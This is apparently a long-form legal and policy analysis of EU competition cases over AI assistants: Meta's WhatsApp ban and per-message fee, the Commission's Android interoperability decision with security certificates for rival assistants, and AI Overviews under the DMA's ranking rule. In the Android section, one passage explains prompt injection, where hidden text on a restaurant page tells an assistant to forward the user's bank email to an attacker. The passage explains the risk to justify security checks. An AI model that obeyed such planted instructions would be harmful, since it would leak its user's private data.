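The law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains why the Broadcom decision helped. In that decision, the Commission took the view that it can act against harm that builds up gradually as a market develops, as well as against an immediate threat. Small AI companies that lose a route to users may decline over a year or two without any single event an authority could point to.

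The DMA also allows interim measures. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, a note by a law firm that often acts for claimants, suggests that the Commission chose Article 102 because the infringement looked serious and the need was urgent. Steptoe argues more convincingly that an order under the DMA would have required an apparent breach of one of its duties, and none fits this case.

### How the Commission reasoned

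The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. It argues that Meta is dominant, that Meta refused access in a way that EU law forbids, that its later fee was another refusal, and that the harm required urgent action.

The Commission defined the market as consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area. It made a preliminary finding that Meta, mainly through WhatsApp, had dominated that market since at least January 2023. WhatsApp has many users in Europe, and people are reluctant to leave an app that all their contacts use, so new messaging services struggle to get started. The Commission did not claim that Meta also dominates AI assistants, and Article 102 did not require it to show this.

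Refusal of access was the hardest legal step. Under the Bronner conditions, Meta would probably have won, since ChatGPT and the others can reach people through their own apps and websites. The Commission relied instead on the Court of Justice's 2025 Android Auto ruling, which dropped the indispensability requirement for platforms developed for others to use. It pointed out that Meta had built the business interface for other companies and had opened it to them by May 2022 at the latest. Until October 2025, Meta's terms did not exclude general-purpose assistants. The Commission therefore held, as Schrepel quotes it, that "access does not need to be indispensable". It was enough that Meta's conduct departed from competition on the merits and could exclude rivals.

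The Commission's third step was to treat the fee as equivalent to a refusal, because rivals could not pay it and stay in business. By the time of the order, Meta was no longer refusing anyone and had stopped charging the fee a few weeks earlier. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures.

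The Commission argued that the case was urgent because small companies can still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants. Meta's policy could raise barriers to entry and marginalise the smaller companies. An assistant that loses users also loses what it could have learned from them, so a final decision several years later might restore access only after another company had won the market. Italy's competition authority reasoned similarly. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, it described the present opportunities to train AI models as "unrepeatable".

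This last step is open to question. ChatGPT left WhatsApp in January 2026 and still reached a billion monthly users by August, so OpenAI was hardly at risk of irreparable harm. The argument is stronger for companies like Luzia or Agentik, which have no well-known app of their own to send users to. If those are the rivals at risk, the Commission has to show that losing them would damage competition as a whole, and that access to WhatsApp would have made a real difference to them. The Android Auto ruling helps the Commission a little, because it allows a refusal of access to be abusive even if the excluded companies keep growing.

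### What the fee would have cost a rival

In Europe, Meta's fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. According to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), the fee applied to each "service message", a free-form reply that an assistant sends within 24 hours of a user's last message. Users' messages to the assistant were free, but if the assistant answered one question with three messages, the assistant's maker paid three times.

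Someone who gets ten replies a day receives about 300 a month.

| Use per person per month | At the lowest European rate | At the highest European rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 replies, one message each | €0.49 | €1.32 |
| 100 replies, one message each | €4.90 | €13.23 |
| 300 replies, one message each | €14.70 | €39.69 |
| 300 replies, three messages each | €44.10 | €119.07 |

These sums come on top of the cost of running the model. In a country with high fees, a regular user would use up most or all of a €20 monthly subscription, and most people who use AI assistants pay nothing. An occasional user would cost little, so a company might have afforded a trial version on WhatsApp that answered a few questions and then sent people to its own app. But the total fee rose with every reply, so the heaviest users would have cost the most. The figures support the Commission's view that a rival could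 not offer a full free assistant like Meta's on these terms.

Meta stated in March 2026 that its new charges applied only to AI providers and that other businesses could still reply to customers for free. If the fee had been meant to cover the cost of delivering messages, Meta should also have charged other businesses, such as hotels, for the same kind of message.

Since 1 October 2026 Meta has charged all businesses for replies after the first 1,000 a month from each phone number. In Brazil, where rival assistants still have to pay, Meta (2026) puts the rate for delivering an ordinary reply at 0.68 US cents. AI Productivity's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil* reports a rate of 6.25 cents for AI providers from March, about nine times as much. At these rates, 300 replies a month would cost an AI provider $18.75 instead of $2.04.

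Meta also sells businesses an AI agent that answers their customers, charging about 4 to 5 cents per message for both the AI processing and the delivery. In Brazil, the provider of a rival assistant therefore pays Meta more to deliver an answer than a shop pays Meta to write and deliver one. The comparison is imperfect because the shop's agent only has to discuss the shop, and Meta may be pricing it low to attract customers, but it still makes the fee for assistants hard to explain by Meta's costs.

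### Meta's defence

Meta has defended the ban mainly on technical grounds. A spokesperson told the legal news service Law360 that AI chatbots had put a strain on WhatsApp, which was not designed to support them (*EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals*). The claim is plausible, since a conversation with a general assistant can go on for hours, whereas a question about a parcel takes two or three messages, and tens of millions of people had tried ChatGPT on the app. But Meta had carried this traffic since 2023, and in March 2026 it offered to carry it again for a fee. If its systems could cope with paying assistants, capacity can't have been the reason for a complete ban. Meta could also have limited the number of messages per assistant. Ribera added that the order requires no new engineering, only a return to what Meta was doing until January.

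The spokesperson also argued that there was no reason to intervene because "there are many AI options". People can download an assistant from an app store, open one in a browser or find one built into their phone. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected the argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp. The Commission regards the app as an important entry point to consumers, which is sufficient under its reading of Android Auto. Meta's argument would be much stronger under the older test, where a single good substitute can defeat a claim.

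After the order, Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for nothing, which it called "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This was only partly right when Meta said it in June, because European companies paid for messages they initiated, such as advertisements, but not for replies to customers. The complaint has become fairer since October, when Meta began charging other businesses for replies. A small hotel in Spain now pays once it has used up its free messages, while OpenAI would pay nothing however many it sent. Meta announced the new charges about three weeks after the order, so the difference in treatment results from its own decision as well as the Commission's.

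Meta's behaviour outside Europe suggests that it imposed the ban because keeping rival assistants off WhatsApp is worth more to it than their fees. Its terms allow general-purpose assistants only in countries "where Meta is legally required to permit this use case". Elsewhere they are barred even if they are willing to pay. If Meta expected to profit from the fee, it would presumably offer access everywhere. The fee might not cover what these assistants cost Meta, but that seems unlikely given its other prices. A preference for keeping rivals out would also fit the Commission's view that Meta expected to use WhatsApp's reach to help its own assistant.

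### Is the legal test new?

Schrepel compares the decision with 108 earlier Commission decisions and EU court judgments on access to a dominant company's facilities, from 73 cases going back to 1974. He objects to the test and the price.

In several earlier cases, a dominant company had also stopped supplying a customer. The Commission and the courts applied the strict rules on refusals to deal and treated the past supply as one factor. In a case about spare parts for watches, the Commission found that past supply was not enough by itself. In the WhatsApp decision, the Commission set the strict rules aside because Meta had developed the interface for others and given them access. Schrepel found no earlier Commission decision that did this.

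The test is new, but that does not make it wrong. The Court of Justice decided Android Auto only in February 2025, so the Commission had little time to apply it before this case. The energy company in Android Auto had never had access to the platform. If a platform owner can break the law by refusing to admit a newcomer, the case against expelling companies it admitted years ago seems at least as strong. Meta might answer that it built the interface for businesses to talk to their customers and never meant it to host competitors of its own assistant, but it did not state this in its terms until October 2025.

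The Commission also dismissed the argument that forced sharing discourages investment. It found that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access" and could not afterwards rely on its incentives. This makes sense for an interface that already exists. But the owner of the next platform will know about the WhatsApp case when it decides whether to open an interface to outsiders. It may charge from the first day or write terms that exclude future competitors, and users would then lose some of the outside products the Commission wants to protect. The 2025 Wolters Kluwer post counters that an owner who keeps everyone out must do all the innovating itself and may lose to a more open platform. This argument is weaker where the owner is dominant, because few people would leave WhatsApp over a missing AI assistant.

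Schrepel points out that no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set the price of access at zero. The Court of Justice said in Android Auto that the platform owner may charge an appropriate fee. The Commission can defend the zero price as a temporary return to the situation before the ban, and Ribera described the aim as protecting "the status quo". But the order can last until June 2029, a long time in this market, and the Commission has not said what fee would be lawful. Meta knows only that €0.0490 is too much. The rate Meta now charges other businesses for replies would be an obvious candidate, since rivals could not then complain that they were treated worse than a hotel or a bank. Small assistants might still find it expensive, because they send far more messages per user than a hotel does.

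Lawyers disagree about what the Commission will ultimately have to prove. Steptoe, writing before the full decision was published, expected the main investigation to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or only useful. The Commission's published reasoning avoids that question. If the EU courts decide that Android Auto does not cover this interface, the Commission would have to prove that access is indispensable, and ChatGPT's growth without WhatsApp would make that difficult.

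### Italy, Brazil and Türkiye

Authorities in several countries have acted, and a rival assistant's position depends on where its users live. Meta bases its charges on the country code of each user's phone number.

| User's country | Access for rival assistants | Price of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Since the national order of December 2025 | €0.0572 from 16 February 2026, free since 13 May |
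| Other EEA countries | Since 11 March 2026, after the ban of 15 January | €0.0490 to €0.1323 at first, free since 13 May |
| Brazil | Open under legal obligation | Fee since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Since 15 October 2026 | Free |
| Rest of the world | Banned | No paid access |

Meta first tried the fee in Italy. When the Italian authority widened its case in November 2025, it considered suspending the ban and stopping Meta from changing WhatsApp in ways that gave Meta AI still more prominence at rivals' expense. It ordered the suspension in December. Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third-party AI chatbots on WhatsApp* reports that Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal. In February, Meta began charging €0.0572 for each reply, which would have come to €17.16 a month for the user with 300 replies. Because the order restored access without fixing a price,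 Meta could replace the ban with a charge, which explains why the Commission specified the old terms in June.

Rival assistants can use WhatsApp in Brazil, but in October 2026 Meta still listed the country among those where it charges them. The maker of a rival assistant pays for every answer it sends a Brazilian user, while the same person can use Meta AI for free in the same app.

The Turkish authority's case is wider than the Commission's order. It covers the integration of Meta AI into WhatsApp as well as the exclusion of rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye opens probe into Meta's AI practices, imposes interim measure* (2026). In June 2026 the authority announced an interim measure that gave Meta one month to open WhatsApp to competing chatbots. Meta's price list shows Türkiye as open from 15 October.

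### The appeal, and whether rivals have come back

Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. It can argue that there was no urgency or that the harm would not have been irreparable. A 2001 case is an encouraging precedent for Meta. Under the older rules, the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data. The court suspended them within a few months, according to Steptoe, because the Commission's legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm could be repaired. The Commission later withdrew the measures. Meta's case differs in one important respect, because the Commission can cite a recent judgment of the EU's highest court on platforms built for others.

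An appeal does not automatically suspend an order. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. Meta's price list for October 2026 shows free access throughout the European Economic Area, so its published prices comply with the order.

WABetaInfo reported just after the order that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had confirmed plans to return to WhatsApp, though both had said in 2025 that they would have preferred to stay. They have since moved their WhatsApp users to their own apps, where they control the design, keep the whole conversation and can sell subscriptions without going through Meta. If they returned, they would have to offer the service in some countries and withhold it in most others, under terms that a court might annul.

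Smaller companies have more to gain from returning to WhatsApp, because it could give them users they cannot reach through their own apps. They also risk more, because the free terms end when the Commission closes its investigation or in June 2029, whichever comes first, and a start-up that had built its business on WhatsApp could then face a fee that has not yet been set.

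## Gemini and rival assistants on Android phones

Android users can easily install a rival assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, whereas Meta could keep rivals off WhatsApp altogether. But Google's assistant, Gemini, is part of the system, while rivals run as ordinary apps with little access to other apps or the phone's controls. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a specification decision setting out how Google must give rivals the same access under the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) of the DMA. Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

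### Ordering the usual meal

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), a set of questions and answers on the decision, mentions a user who asks an assistant to order food "as usual". Suppose this user is bathing a child and the phone is on a shelf with its screen off.

Listening for voice requests all day on the phone's main processor would drain the battery, so Android uses a small low-power chip that recognises "Hey Google" and then wakes the rest of the phone. Scott Morton reports that Google has not let other developers use the chip this way. To use a rival assistant, the user has to unlock the phone and open an app.

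Next, the assistant has to interpret "as usual". Android apps can store data in AppSearch, a shared index on the phone, and a delivery app could keep past orders there. Only the default assistant can search the index, and only one app can be the default at a time. Any other assistant has to ask the user which restaurant and which dish.

To place a delivery order, an assistant can call ready-made functions if the app offers them. If not, it can work through the app's screens as a person would, in a separate virtual window. Google reserves both methods for its own services. A rival could still order through its own servers, but only from delivery companies it has a deal with.

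Finally, the assistant needs computing resources. A task may take a minute or two with the screen off, and Android limits what ordinary apps can do in the background, so a rival assistant might have to stop halfway. Some steps, such as recognising speech, run faster on a model stored on the phone than on a distant server.

A rival that lacks any one of these abilities leaves the user to finish the order by hand.

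### What Google has to open

The decision covers 11 Android features in four groups, which match the four steps. For some of these features, Google may require a certificate first.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Open over the current screen and use what is on it | No |
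| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Answer to its own spoken name, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Apps' data stored on the phone | Search in one place what apps and the user have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Follow the microphone, camera, screen and speakers in real time | No |
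| Actions | Structured integration | Use functions that apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app step by step in a separate window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Built-in models | Use Android's own models, such as Gemini Nano, on equal terms | No |
| Resources | A rival's own models | Install and run them on the phone's chips | No |
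| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, on Android phones from every manufacturer. The access must be as effective as the access Google's own services get, so Google can't make it harder to use with extra settings and warnings. Users still have to give consent. Outside developers decide whether their apps share data with assistants, but Google must allow sharing from some of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps. If Google adds something new to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's services.

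Google also must not require an assistant to be the default before giving it access. Someone could keep Gemini for directions and use Claude for email, calling each by name. Scott Morton, writing before the final decision, thought this would weaken Google's ability to control a single default as it had in search.

The decision gives rivals equal functions but not equal prominence. Phone makers may still preinstall an assistant, set it as the default and charge for the position, so contracts like those American courts have examined remain possible. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, a blog post on the April draft, pointed out that little in the draft would tell users they could choose another assistant. ChatGPT is already well known, but a start-up must still persuade people to install its app before it can benefit from the new access.

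Google has to make the changes in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has a year longer, until Android 19 or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. This feature is treated separately because the low-power chip has a small, fixed memory and each wake word needs its own sound model. The April draft accepted that the chip could limit how many models ran at once, but it set no minimum number, as the same post noted. Google could therefore blame the hardware for a low limit, and outsiders would find this hard to check.

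### Who gets a certificate

Without a certificate, a rival assistant could hear the request for the usual meal but could not look up past orders or operate the delivery app. The five features that may require a certificate are also those that contribute most to an assistant's usefulness. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a later post on the same blog, explains the conditions in detail.

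The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it work out and carry out what the user wants on its own, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", the dangers of software that acts for its user. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists them. Google must turn these conditions into objective, non-discriminatory criteria and may not add commercial requirements.

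The timetable is tight:

- By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms, on which the Commission and other companies can comment.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications.
- Within four weeks of receiving an application, the assessor must reach a decision.

A developer who applies on the first day should have an answer by 29 May, about two months before the last date for opening the features. If the answer is no, two months may not be enough to fix the problem and apply again.

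Independent certifiers will assess assistants alongside Google. That could spare a developer from showing its security arrangements to a direct competitor. But the certifiers' independence is limited because Google approves them, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals.

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant from the five features, but only with "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that could seriously and immediately harm users. The July post objects that the decision leaves Google to assemble this evidence and does not specify how strong it must be. It adds that Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps, such as Play Protect, have a record of false alarms.

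Someone needs the power to suspend an assistant quickly. If one were sending people's private messages to strangers, users could not wait months for a regulator, and Google would probably be the first to notice. But Google would also gain from a mistaken suspension, because the rival would stop placing orders and reading calendars for its users while Gemini still worked. Requiring an outside body to confirm each suspension within a few days would keep most of the protection for users and make Google much less tempted to suspend rivals without good reason.

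Oddly, an assistant needs a certificate to switch off Bluetooth but not to receive live data from the microphone, camera and screen. For that data, it needs only the user's consent, on the same terms as Google's services.

### The Apple decision and the risks of agents

In March 2025 the Commission adopted a similar decision against Apple, about how well other companies' devices, such as smartwatches and headphones, work with iPhones. It took a much harder line on who may decide which companies benefit, writing that the choice "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also said that a gatekeeper could not exclude companies for lack of trust, because trust is a subjective judgement that nobody else can verify. The Commission interpreted the legislative history to mean that lawmakers had considered and rejected security and data protection as separate grounds for refusing access,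 leaving only the integrity of the system.

Wolters Kluwer's July post calls the two decisions a "blatant contradiction" and says the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees assistants that act on their own as a different kind of risk from headphones. The condition about a developer's procedures and reputation is largely about trust, and Google will apply it.

Assistants pose security risks that headphones do not. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an assistant will read. For example, an assistant might check a restaurant's page before ordering, and the page might contain a line, invisible to people, instructing it to forward the user's latest bank email to the attacker. An assistant that can only talk might repeat something silly, but one that can also read mail and send messages might forward the email.

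Apple (2026) made this argument in its response to the consultation on the April draft. It wrote that the draft relied on consent screens, which assume that people can understand and manage permissions that run all the time and interact with one another. Encryption does not solve the problem either, since it cannot protect data from a program that already has permission to read it. Apple was also defending itself, stressing that the draft had no legal effect on its own products and warning against applying the same measures to iPhones. That interest does not make its technical point wrong, and the certificate partly answers it.

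Gemini also reads web pages and emails written by strangers, so the danger exists whichever company makes the assistant. This supports requiring every assistant on the phone, including Google's, to pass a security test. It is a much weaker argument for letting Google choose the certifiers and the appeal body. If Gemini had to pass the same test before an outside assessor, Google would have an incentive to keep the criteria reasonable.

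The requirement of advanced reasoning is harder to defend on safety grounds. A simple assistant that does one job, such as reading out and answering messages for blind users, may be less dangerous than a general one, yet it could fail the requirement. Google must offer services other than AI assistants a separate route to the features, so the effect on specialised products will depend largely on whether they can use that route.

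Apple proposed a different solution, in which the operating system would run its own trusted agent and rival assistants would send it their requests. In the meal example, the rival would pass on "order the usual", and the system's agent would look up the past orders, operate the delivery app and report back. The rival would never handle the raw data, so an attacker who fooled it could do less damage. But the rival could be no better at these tasks than the system's agent, which its competitor would have built. The July decision instead gives certified assistants direct access, and each must withstand attacks by itself.

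Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act, in full effect since December 2025, also stops Apple and Google from denying outside apps the phone functions that their own apps use, at the same level of performance. Unlike Article 6(7), it expressly allows restrictions for cybersecurity, the protection of users' data and the protection of minors, provided that a measure less harmful to competition could not easily achieve the same aim. The Japanese regulator can therefore assess a certificate for assistants directly against these aims, while the Commission has to consider it under the integrity of the system. When the Japanese law took full effect, it led Apple to let iPhone users in Japan open a rival voice assistant with the side button, which opens Siri elsewhere.

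### From the April draft to the July decision

The Commission published its draft on 27 April 2026 and accepted comments until 13 May. The final version gives Google more time and more control.

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Most features | By 1 January 2027, a few by mid-2027 | By 1 August 2027 |
| Several wake words at once | By 1 January 2027, or 1 July 2027 for wake words that users record themselves | By 1 August 2028 |
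| Certificate | None | Google may require one for five features |
| Google's progress reports | Public version of every report | Public version of the final report on each feature, others if the Commission asks |
| Technical method | Often a named type of interface | More often only the result |

The last row refers to APIs, the documented interfaces through which one program calls another. For wake words, the draft would have required Google to create an API or open an existing one so that developers could register their sound models. The decision requires only that developers be able to register them. The July post criticises the change because outsiders can test a published interface and report faults, whereas the Commission must now find out by experiment whether a rival gets what Gemini gets. The new wording has some merit, though. Critics had accused the Commission of designing an operating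 system, and Google's engineers probably know better than officials how to build a given function.

Testing for equality will be difficult in any case. When several programs compete for the same chip, the delay falls mostly on those with the lowest priority. A rival's assistant might respond more slowly because Google favours Gemini or because the phone is busy, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The Apple decision set figures for delay and data speed in one of Apple's wireless features. According to the April post, the draft for Android has fewer such benchmarks, perhaps because AI performance is harder to express in numbers. With fewer public reports as well, rivals will have less evidence to support a complaint.

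The Commission says the decision covers 11 features, while the July post says it kept 12 of the draft's 13. The counts differ because the draft had separate headings for proactive suggestions, such as showing a flight number when someone asks about it, and for integration with Google's own apps, and neither is on the Commission's final list. The post counts only the first as dropped. It says the second was renamed "features for access to resources", but that was already the title of one of the draft's four groups.

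Most of the substance of both headings remains. The European Commission now gives proactive suggestions as an example of context-aware intelligence, and places access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps under structured integration. The Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) proposed letting any outside app contribute to proactive suggestions, whether or not it was an AI service. The questions and answers on the final decision do not mention that right, so it may have been dropped.

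### Will rivals use the access?

In *European Commission* (2026), a Daring Fireball post, the technology writer John Gruber calls the scope of the decision "breathtaking". His main prediction is that Google will spend years building the new interfaces and that no major assistant will use them, because they will exist only on Android and only in the EU. There is a precedent in Apple's compliance with the DMA. Apple built a way for other companies to run their own browser engines on iPhones, and Gruber says nobody has released one.

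The comparison is only partly convincing. A browser engine is one of the largest pieces of software a company can maintain, and a separate version for European iPhones is a poor investment. The makers of the main assistants already have Android apps, and connecting these to new functions should cost far less. They also stand to gain more, since an assistant that can carry out tasks is a much better product than one that only answers questions. The certificate will add to the cost, and OpenAI can afford that more easily than a small European company, although Scott Morton hoped the measures would encourage investment in such companies.

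Gruber also fears that assistants will drain batteries and that companies such as Meta could use data from people's phones to target advertisements. The certificate and the suspension power are checks on rivals, at least for the five restricted features, although Gruber writes that Google may apply no checks or oversight to them. For other features, protection comes from users' consent and from EU rules on data protection and product security, which still apply.

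In another of Gruber's scenarios, Google removes Gemini's special access in Europe, so that every assistant is equally limited. This might well comply with the wording of Article 6(7), which requires equal access to whatever Google's own services use. But Gruber is unsure whether the decision allows it, and removing functions that people already use would be unpopular. Delaying new functions is easier. Google's own service cannot use a new function in Europe until the interface for rivals is ready, and Gruber expects new features to reach Europe late or never. Apple's delay of its AI features in 2024 makes that plausible, but the length of any delay depends partly on Google, because designing a function for outside use from the start should take less extra time than adding the interface afterwards.

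### Google's objections and the court case

On the day the Commission announced its decision, Google's lawyer Kent Walker said that its orders "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans" (quoted by Foo in a news agency report). He added that Google had repeatedly offered ways to protect users while meeting the aims of the DMA, and that the Commission had discounted extensive evidence of harm. The Commission responds in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) that the measures contain "robust safeguards" for privacy, security and the integrity of the device.

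Walker was speaking about two orders, because the Commission issued a separate one on the same day about sharing data from Google Search. Google challenged both, and some press reports mixed its arguments. According to *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026), Google warned that rivals could see people's personal search queries without enough anonymisation. That warning concerns the search order, not wake words or screen automation. The headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) also refers to the search order.

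According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, Alphabet and Google Ireland brought the Android case (T-639/26) on 28 September 2026 and asked the General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google gave security risks and weaker privacy safeguards for European users as its grounds for both challenges.

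The certificate makes Google's security argument harder to win than it would have been against the April draft, because Google can now refuse the most sensitive access to an assistant that fails a security test. A partial annulment might be a more realistic aim. Google could, for instance, challenge the access to live microphone and camera data, which needs no certificate.

In its response to the draft, Apple argues that Article 6(7) covers only features that already exist and that the gatekeeper's own services use through the operating system. On that reading, the Commission cannot require new functions, access to services that do not depend on the operating system, or support for uses that the gatekeeper does not pursue itself. Apple also argues that the Commission treats the same software both as a feature that Google must share and as a service that benefits from sharing. This is a real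 difficulty with Gemini, which is partly a product that competes with ChatGPT and partly a set of models built into Android. The final decision limits access to built-in models to those that belong to Android and that Google already offers to other developers, which should make this point easier for the Commission to defend.

Apple has its own case against the 2025 decision on connected devices. Digital Watch's *Apple sues European Commission over DMA interoperability ruling* reports that Apple told the General Court the decision would harm privacy and innovation, and that Apple says it would mainly benefit "data-hungry" companies such as Meta and Samsung. The Commission has not yet issued measures on AI assistants for iPhones. If it does, Apple can cite the certificate as a safeguard the Commission has already accepted for Google.

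Google has to keep preparing Android 18 while the case runs, unless the court orders otherwise. Google must publish its draft terms for certificates on 1 February 2027, but the General Court often takes two years or more to decide a competition case of this size. Rivals will therefore probably use the new functions for some time before they learn whether they can keep them.

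## AI answers in Google Search

On Android, Google has to give rival assistants the same functions as Gemini. In Search, it can make the simpler argument that the text Gemini writes at the top of the page isn't a separate product. If that is right, the DMA's ban on self-preferencing in ranking does not apply, because the ban concerns how a gatekeeper ranks its other services and leaves it free to improve its search engine.

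Google Search shows AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary links, and also offers AI Mode, a separate, conversational version of search. Suppose someone asks AI Mode whether they can take a cat by train from Brussels to London. AI Mode splits the question into several searches, perhaps one on the train companies' rules and another on the papers a cat needs. Google's search engine finds the pages, and Gemini uses them to write one answer with links. Engineers call this grounding, because the model relies on pages just retrieved as well as on what it learned in training. The user can then ask a follow-up question, and can also start a chat from an AI Overview.

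AI Overviews have spread quickly. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found AI summaries on 18% of the searches made by a panel of American adults. The latest figure, from Ramzanali and Thayer, is over 43% of searches in May 2026. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the increase is too large to be only a difference in method.

### The July 2026 decision on Google's own services

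The European Commission ended its long-running case about favouritism in Google Search on 23 July 2026. It found that Google had breached Article 6(5), the ranking rule, and fined it €460 million. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) gives a larger total because it includes €430 million for a separate breach in Google's app store.

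The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* sets out the test that the Commission applied to each of them:

1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears on the results page.
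2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear there.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

Most of the argument was about what makes a service distinct. The law defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns information related to the query. The Commission held that a box on the results page is a distinct service if people can use it to compare offers and start a purchase, or to do things unrelated to searching the web. A box is also distinct if Google fills it from a limited set of sources. For example, Google takes its sports results mainly from data it licenses, and it writes the code of its solitaire game itself.

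Google relied on the law's broad definition of a search result. It argued that crawling websites is only one way to collect information, and that the Commission should have produced evidence of what users think they are using. The Commission agreed that results can take any format, but it judged each box by what people can do in it and refused to make its assessment depend on surveys.

A rival service counts as similar if it performs the same tasks, even if users would not regard it as a substitute. Favourable treatment includes any kind of prominence, such as pictures, size and position.

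The fine was about 0.13% of Google's annual turnover, against a legal maximum of 10%. The Commission set it low partly because this was one of the first decisions under the law. The order to stop matters more than the fine. Google had 60 days either to give similar services the same prominence as its own or to stop giving its own services prominence. If it fails to comply, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

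On 8 September Google changed its European results page. A specialised search engine, such as a hotel comparison site, now appears at the top, with two more shown below it in less detail. A row of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants follows, without live prices. Google called this the biggest drop in quality in its search engine's history. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Google is the only source of the figures behind that claim. Google executive Nick Fox blamed the order for "boosting online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses". His objection has some merit, because a hotel that used to get a booking directly may now pay commission to a comparison site. Google has said it intends to appeal, according to PYMNTS.

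### Do AI Overviews break the same rule?

Neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode is among the nine services in the July decision, so the Commission has not ruled on whether they are lawful. It said only that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both and that talks would continue. PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* reports that the Commission gave no timetable.

The reasoning can still be applied to them.

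| Feature on the results page | Where the content comes from | What people can do there | Distinct service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel box | Web pages, licensed data, hotels' own data | Filter and compare offers | Yes |
| Sports results | Mostly licensed data | Read scores | Yes |
| Solitaire | Google's own code | Play | Yes |
| AI Overview | Web pages, summarised by Gemini | Read, follow links, start a chat | Undecided |
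| AI Mode | Web pages, summarised by Gemini | Hold a conversation | Undecided |

Google's case is strongest for a short AI Overview that answers a factual question. The user types a query, Google searches the open web, and the result is a direct answer, which the law expressly counts as a search result. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court also interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly in a surgeon's lawsuit against Google.

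The case for treating an AI answer as part of search is weaker when the answer does what one of the nine services does. The Commission treats Google's translation box as distinct from search because translating a phrase is not searching the web. Gemini can translate the same phrase in an AI Overview, and it would be odd if Google could avoid the rule by using a language model. The same applies to an answer that compares five laptops by price and links to shops. The case is weaker still for AI Mode, because people can use it to draft a letter or plan a diet, and these are not obviously functions of a search engine.

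On 16 July, a week before the fine, the Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals and held that chatbots with search functions are search engines. Google could now reply that if ChatGPT is a search engine when it looks things up, so is AI Mode, and Google is only showing people its search engine. The Commission could answer that AI Mode contains a search engine and adds a distinct assistant to it, since its decision says a search engine can be "part of a broader service". Google's own position is no more consistent, because it argued in the data case that chatbots are virtual assistants and not search engines, which is close to what a rival would argue about AI Mode.

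Even if an AI answer is a distinct service, the Commission would have to identify similar services that appear on the results page. ChatGPT and Perplexity offer the closest equivalents, but Google's results normally include only their home pages, if anything. Many websites that explain things do appear, and under the July test they need only perform the same tasks to count as similar. A medical site that explains a drug's side effects arguably does so. But that reading would make nearly every informative website a competitor of AI Overviews, and courts might hesitate to accept it.

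The prominence Google gives AI Overviews would be easy to show, because they sit above everything else in a format that no other company can use. Google could argue that it treats websites well by linking to them inside the answer. The Commission rejected a similar argument in July, when it held that if other companies must become Google's partners to be equally prominent, they become suppliers of Google's own service.

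A remedy would be harder to design than the one for hotels. Google could hardly show answers from five assistants at once, and each answer would cost its maker money to produce. The step from summary to chat would be easier to open to rivals. Beside the button that continues the conversation in AI Mode, Google could add one that sends the question to an assistant of the user's choice. This would leave the summary unchanged and address the step that most directly steers people towards Gemini.

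### Publishers who cannot refuse

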